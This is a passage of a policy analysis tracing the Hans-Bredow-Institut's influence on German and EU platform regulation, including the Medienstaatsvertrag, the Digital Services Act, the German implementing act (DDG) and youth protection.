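The Länder also kept the threshold of one million users, now measured as a monthly average over six months. HBI had asked for a different measure altogether. Averaging matches a suggestion by two lawyers at the Mainz Media Institute, Cornils and Liesem, in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrages der Rundfunkkommission der Länder*.

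HBI was one of several advisers. The media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, for instance, had commissioned a legal opinion on the regulation of intermediaries from the Freiburg law professor Boris Paal, who delivered *Intermediäre* (2018) six months before HBI's first comment. Only the transparency duty can be traced fairly clearly to HBI, through the commission's 2016 proposals. The Länder overrode the institute's advice three times on the ban, which gives the media authorities their strongest power over rankings.

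### The case for restraint

Matthias Cornils and Kerstin Liesem shared many of HBI's doubts and developed them into a more general argument. In their view, the Länder were regulating under uncertainty, because communication researchers had not confirmed that intermediaries fragment society or leave people less well informed. They argued that the constitution allows lawmakers to guard against a possible danger to democratic debate but does not require these particular rules, so lawmakers should interfere as little as possible with the rights of companies and users.

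Cornils and Liesem also doubted the danger on commercial grounds. Intermediaries succeed by giving people what they are looking for, so a search engine that followed its own political agenda would destroy its business. They argued that every ranking treats content unequally, and that an authority could hardly enforce a ban without examining the details of the algorithm. The transparency duty could also help website owners manipulate the results. They conceded that the ban might have some symbolic effect.

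The commercial argument has merit, but it assumes that users would notice the bias and could easily leave. That is doubtful for social networks, given the ties that Kluth and Schulz described. The risk of losing users also would not deter an owner who cared more about political influence than profit.

The digital industry wanted still less regulation. In its submission to the joint commission, *Anregungen an die Bund Laender Kommission*, the industry association BITKOM asked that platform rules, if they were still necessary at all, be limited to checking for abuse after the event. It also wanted companies to be compensated where the law interfered with their business models. An abuse check is inexpensive and leaves room for new services, but it relies on someone detecting the abuse, and outsiders can rarely see how a ranking came about.

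### The case for stricter rules

Those who find the treaty too weak argue that having hundreds of newspapers and channels does little for public debate if a few companies decide which of them people see. They say the Länder should not wait for proof of manipulation, because by the time there is proof, the damage to an election or a newspaper might be impossible to undo.

In April 2026 Christoph Busch and Jan Oster, two professors, made this case for the conference of chairs of the media authorities' supervisory bodies. Busch and Oster (2026), in *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Gutachten „Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt“*, pointed out that the MStV treats intermediaries more mildly than media platforms, although both strongly affect how people form opinions. They recommended bringing the two closer together and proposed that:

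- intermediaries might have to ensure that users see minority and opposing views as well as those they share
- some of them, such as very large online platforms, should give preference to especially trustworthy sources, including public broadcasters and other quality journalism
- the Länder should consider a separate legal category for content generated by AI systems such as ChatGPT and Gemini
- merger control, which in the MStV covers only private broadcasting, should extend to all media

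The first two proposals go well beyond the 2020 ban, which only restricts how a company may treat journalism. They would require companies to promote some content, and someone would have to decide which sources count as trustworthy and which opinions as opposing. Schulz and Dreyer did not want the state to have this power. Cornils and Liesem had cited compulsory exposure to particular information, with no way to opt out, as an example of excessive regulation. Busch and Oster do not explain in their recommendations how an authority could make such choices and stay independent of government. Their clients would also gain powers from the proposals.

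Busch and Oster are close to HBI on merger control, as HBI had asked for a reform of concentration law in both of its comments. They could add that the European Media Freedom Act, an EU regulation, now calls for a review of media mergers in general. If the Länder widen merger control, the EU requirement is more likely to be the cause than HBI's advice.

Stricter duties would also conflict with the country-of-origin principle, as the NetzDG did. Busch and Oster want the state treaties amended so that German media law, especially its rules protecting minors, also applies to platforms based in other member states. But the principle is part of EU law, which the Länder cannot change by treaty, and the DSA now regulates many of the same services.

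## The Digital Services Act, age limits and AI regulation

The DSA moved much of platform law from Berlin and the state capitals to Brussels, where HBI has less capacity to advise. HBI's clearest European role was Schulz's chairing of the committee behind the 2018 recommendation of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The recommendation did not bind the EU institutions that adopted the DSA in October 2022.

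### Traces in the DSA

Several provisions of the DSA are close to what Schulz had wanted in the dispute over the NetzDG. Platforms must decide on reports of illegal content promptly and carefully, but the DSA sets no 24-hour or seven-day limit. Users can challenge a removal, first with the platform and then before an outside dispute body. Each member state must have a coordinator that is completely independent of government. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2023), an association that litigates to defend civil rights, thought the Federal Office of Justice was far from meeting that standard.

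The dispute bodies also somewhat resemble regulated self-regulation, because private organisations can run them and a public authority certifies them. But the DSA covers illegal content of every kind, while Schulz had wanted a shorter list of offences.

These matches are weak evidence of influence, because many others wanted remedies for users and EU data protection law already required independent authorities. The case that German law influenced the DSA is stronger. Mast told the Bundestag's digital affairs committee in February 2024 that the MStV and the NetzDG had inspired the EU, according to the *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2024). But HBI had opposed important parts of both laws, so anything the EU borrowed from them was not necessarily HBI's idea.

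HBI can influence the law more directly now that the DSA is in force. Mast, Kettemann, Dreyer and Schulz edited a legal commentary that explains the DSA and the Digital Markets Act article by article. German courts and authorities often consult such books when a provision is unclear.

One unclear provision is Article 53, which lets users complain to their national coordinator. Read literally, it might require the coordinator to examine every complaint before passing it on. The HBI commentary limits this duty to checking which country is responsible. Under a rival commentary, co-edited by the Mannheim law professor Ralf Müller-Terpitz, the coordinator may make a preliminary check but does not have to. An authority can choose either reading, so the HBI commentary gives the institute some influence, but not sole influence, over how Germany applies the DSA.

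### Mast's opinion on the German act

Germany still had to decide who would enforce the DSA. The European Commission supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and national authorities supervise most of the rest. The government's bill for the DDG placed the German coordinator inside the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy. The bill also added an advisory board of academics, civil society groups and business associations.

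HBI had already criticised an earlier draft from the digital ministry in detail on 25 September 2023. That draft would have abolished the internal review of the coordinator's decisions and the right to appeal against a first court ruling on them. The government removed both restrictions. But the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte had objected to limits on legal remedies a month before HBI did, so the change cannot be credited to HBI alone.

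Mast's *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger des Deutschen Bundestages zum Entwurf des Digitale-Dienste-Gesetzes (DDG)* (2024) then examined the bill itself. The opinion is dated 19 February, two days before the expert hearing, and lists 23 conclusions, some of which simply approve of the bill. Mast told the committee that lawmakers had done a thankless task fairly well.

The committee proposed its changes on 20 March in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2024). The governing Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats voted for the amended bill, and the CDU/CSU and AfD voted against it. The Bundestag (2024) passed it the next day.

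The table compares Mast's main requests with the committee's changes. Its middle column covers the other experts' opening statements and *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines deutschen Digitale-Dienste-Gesetzes vom 22. Dezember 2023* (Jaursch 2024), a paper on the same bill from the same month by Julian Jaursch of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung. Svea Windwehr spoke for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, Lina Ehrig for the consumer federation vzbv, Matthias Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Tobias Schmid for the state media authorities.

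| Mast's request | Others who wanted it | Committee's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant expertise for the coordinator's head | Jaursch, Windwehr | Adopted |
| One German vote on the European board, cast by the coordinator | Jaursch, Ehrig, Windwehr | Adopted |
| Advisory board also advises the other authorities | – | Adopted |
| Publication of the advisory board's papers | Jaursch, Windwehr | Adopted |
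| Less ministerial control of the advisory board's rules of procedure | – | Adopted, and went further: no approval needed |
| Rights to information for the advisory board | – | Partly adopted: on request, normally at meetings |
| Clearer division of youth-protection powers | Müller-Terpitz, Schmid | Partly adopted |
| Advisory board elects or proposes the coordinator's head | – | Rejected |
| Narrow list of crimes that platforms must report to the police | Spielkamp, Windwehr | Rejected, but the explanation names likely offences |
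| Whistleblower protection for reports of DSA breaches | – | Rejected |
| A different name for the law | – | Rejected |

### How much came from Mast

The best evidence of influence is that the Bundestag committee, in explaining a change to the rules on the advisory board, repeated a sentence of Mast's almost exactly. Mast had argued that the board should have rights to information from the coordinator and the other authorities, "um seiner Tätigkeit wirksam nachgehen zu können" (so that it can do its work effectively), and the committee's explanation begins with the same words. It also provides for members to be bound to confidentiality, as Mast had suggested.

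The committee did not credit Mast, but unless both texts drew on an earlier one, its drafters copied from his opinion. The idea of a right to information for the board was not new, as the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte had asked in 2023 whether the board would have one. The wording is still a much firmer link to HBI than anything in the public record on the NetzDG or the MStV.

The committee also followed Mast's view of the board's role. At the hearing, Mast and Spielkamp both called the planned board a toothless tiger. Spielkamp wanted clear rules on how the coordinator must deal with the board's opinions, and Windwehr wanted the coordinator to account for what it did with them. Mast thought that a duty to consider the board's advice would be lawful but of little use, because the advice would mostly concern general questions, and that a duty to follow it might breach the coordinator's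 independence. He preferred to let the board obtain information and criticise the coordinator in public. The committee gave the board both powers and did not require the coordinator to respond.

The rule on expertise came from the ministry's 2023 draft rather than from Mast, and the government later removed it. Mast helped to make the case for it, arguing that a requirement would narrow the field of political appointees and make the head less likely to follow outside pressure unthinkingly. The committee restored most of the ministry's wording but left out the condition that the head must have gained legal knowledge through professional experience.

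A single German vote on the European board of coordinators had even wider support. Mast was particularly worried about delays in a crisis, because the Commission can start some of the DSA's emergency procedures only if the board recommends it, and a dispute over who votes for Germany could delay that recommendation. Jaursch and Ehrig argued more generally that Germany should present a single position.

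Jaursch's part in the debate makes it harder to credit HBI. Mast thanks him for advice and cites him on the head's expertise, the single vote and public information work. Mast also cites a paper by the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte on the vote. Jaursch's think tank had sent the ministry a longer comment in August 2023, a month before HBI sent its own. Several specialists were evidently reading and reinforcing each other's work, and a member of parliament who read the same request in three papers did not need to work out whose it was.

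Some of the committee's changes matched other witnesses' proposals just as closely. Ehrig asked for a new third paragraph in section 20 requiring a user-friendly complaints system, and the committee added one. She and Klaus Müller, the president of the Federal Network Agency, objected to a clause that allowed certain fines only for "persistently" repeated breaches, and the committee deleted the word. The SPD said the coalition had taken up some suggestions from the hearing, but did not name the experts who had made them.

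The least consequential of the failed requests concerned the national law's name. The DSA's official German title translates as "Law on Digital Services", and Mast compared the confusion between the two names to the rival Judean liberation fronts in Monty Python's *Life of Brian*. His objection also had a legal basis, because a national law must not hide the fact that an EU regulation applies directly.

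The proposal to let the advisory board choose the coordinator's head would have changed more. Mast took the idea from the state media authorities, some of whose councils elect their directors. The committee instead required the post to be advertised publicly and left the nomination to the agency's president, who must act independently. Müller-Terpitz had asked for that independence at the hearing.

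### Reports to the police

Article 18 of the DSA obliges hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. In Germany these reports go to the Federal Criminal Police Office. Mast considered the article too vague and expected companies to report too much to avoid breaking it, much as critics of the NetzDG had expected them to delete too much. He thought a short statutory list of serious crimes would reduce the problem, but conceded that foreign companies might ignore it.

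He also thought the government had its priorities wrong. It planned to expand the police unit for online crime from fewer than 50 staff positions to 450 and expected 720,000 cases a year, while the coordinator would get about 77 positions. Windwehr made the same comparison and warned of huge police databases on people who might be innocent.

The committee agreed that Article 18 was very vague but wanted the EU to fix it, and did not add a list of offences to the law. In its explanation, the committee said it expected companies to report mainly sexual offences and offences against life, physical safety and personal freedom. This gives companies some guidance but does not set the kind of binding limit Mast wanted. The government must also report to parliament every year on the number and type of crimes notified. Windwehr had asked for a similar report from the police.

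Mast was less worried than Schulz had been in 2017 that platforms would delete lawful posts. He thought the NetzDG had had very limited effects on content moderation in practice, and that the DSA could do much more to strengthen users' rights. His judgement is notable because it came from Schulz's own institute, though it does not settle the dispute about overblocking. The AfD took up the older argument in the committee, predicting that the threat of penalties would lead platforms to delete posts on a large scale.

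### The domestic agent rule

Mast's least welcome advice concerned the duty to name an agent in Germany, the one substantial part of the NetzDG that the government wanted to keep. The bill would apply this duty only to social networks based outside the EU. Supporters valued the duty because it saves victims of online abuse from pursuing a company abroad. Jens Zimmermann, an SPD member, recalled at the hearing that large platforms had once made themselves unreachable.

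Mast agreed that the rule had protected people well, but thought EU law no longer allowed it. His argument had two steps:

1. The country-of-origin principle is not the obstacle, because it protects only companies established in the EU.
2. The DSA is the obstacle. It already requires platforms to provide a contact point, and those outside the EU to appoint a legal representative. The German rule pursues the same aim more strictly, and a member state may not exceed the DSA's standard unless the DSA permits it.

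The second step depends on what the DSA's own rules cover. Legal scholars disagree about whether the EU representative must accept documents for ordinary civil lawsuits. If it need not, the German rule arguably fills a gap in the DSA. Müller-Terpitz was somewhat more willing to accept this reading but saw a legal risk, which Spielkamp urged lawmakers to take. Susanne Dehmel of Bitkom saw no room for national agents within the EU.

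The Bundestag kept the rule, rejecting HBI's main legal conclusion. In a resolution, it called the concept proven and asked the government to move the rule into a planned law against digital violence. Mast had suggested moving it to that law or the DDG as HBI's second-best option if parliament insisted on keeping it, and Jaursch had made the same suggestion. The Bundestag also asked the government to examine whether the rule could again cover companies based in other EU states, which would bring back the country-of-origin problem.

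### Youth protection and age limits

Article 28 of the DSA requires online platforms to protect minors. The bill split its enforcement between a federal agency for youth protection in the media and the state media authorities. Responsibility depended on whether a measure was a "structural precaution" that the December 2021 version of the Länder's youth media treaty would have required. The treaty does not use that term. Mast called this overly complex, because officials would have to apply old rules hypothetically to find out who was responsible. Neither body would have been responsible for measures that were not structural.

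He proposed giving the federal agency a closed list of measures and leaving everything else to the Länder. The committee filled the gap by giving the media authorities "concrete individual measures" as well. It kept the reference to the 2021 treaty, although Müller-Terpitz and Schmid had also criticised that reference because the Länder often amend the treaty. Schmid had asked for power over individual cases, so the media authorities influenced the change at least as much as HBI did.

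Age limits require someone to supervise the age checks. According to the committee, the media authorities oversee age verification on video-sharing platforms, and the federal agency deals with the general design of services. Article 28 sets no minimum age. Mast, who cites Dreyer's chapter in the HBI commentary among others, reads it as a broad duty that lets a platform choose its own measures if together they protect minors well enough.

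Supporters of a ban see that freedom as the weakness. A fixed age, such as the limit of 15 that France has pursued, is easy to understand, and parents don't have to enforce it alone. An authority can also check more easily whether a platform admits 13-year-olds than whether dozens of design choices together protect them adequately. The main objections are that a ban cuts young people off from lawful information and contact with others, and that adults may have to prove their age too.

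Mast's reasoning about the domestic agent adds a legal objection. If member states may not exceed the DSA's standard, Germany could hardly impose its own age-check duties on platforms. It might set a minimum age in national law and rely on Article 28 to make platforms respect it, but the Commission would then be mainly responsible for enforcement against the largest services. A uniform EU limit would avoid the conflict.

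### Algorithms and AI

The DSA also regulates the algorithms that select and rank posts. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations, and the largest must offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. Mast thought these rules intervened in platform design much more consistently than anything national lawmakers had tried.

Outsiders need data to check whether platforms comply. Spielkamp told the Bundestag committee that AlgorithmWatch had studied Instagram's ranking before a federal election and found that it systematically favoured posts by the AfD. AlgorithmWatch stopped collecting data after Facebook, which owns Instagram, pressured it to end the project. The DSA now gives researchers a right to request data from the largest platforms. Mast advised the Bundestag to leave the details to the Commission, which was preparing EU-wide rules.

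Mast wanted more money for research. The bill gave the coordinator €300,000 a year, which he calculated would pay for about three postdoctoral researchers. Spielkamp said the Instagram study had cost about €80,000, and a joint project on YouTube and TikTok about €1.2 million. The committee did not raise the sum, but it specified that the coordinator could spend it on cooperation with research institutions. HBI could benefit as one of these institutions, so it had its own interest in supporting a larger budget. To guard against conflicts of interest, Mast recommended that academics on the advisory board preferably not apply to the coordinator for platform data.

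HBI studied automated decisions before the DSA existed. In 2018 Dreyer and Schulz examined for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation, how well the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protects people when software makes decisions about them. They found that its rules on automated decisions mainly cover those made without human involvement, so a system that only advises an official or a bank clerk can fall outside them. They also argued that individual rights do little against harm to whole groups, because one person can rarely see that a system treats a group unfairly.

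The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies less on individual complaints. It bans some uses of AI and places duties on those who develop or use high-risk systems before anyone has been harmed. This fits Dreyer and Schulz's criticism, but many researchers and campaign groups had made similar arguments, and the similarity is too general to show that HBI influenced the Act. The institute's visible influence on AI law is therefore slight compared with its influence on the DDG. It expects to have a professorship in computer science from 2028, which could allow it to test AI systems as well as interpret the law on them.
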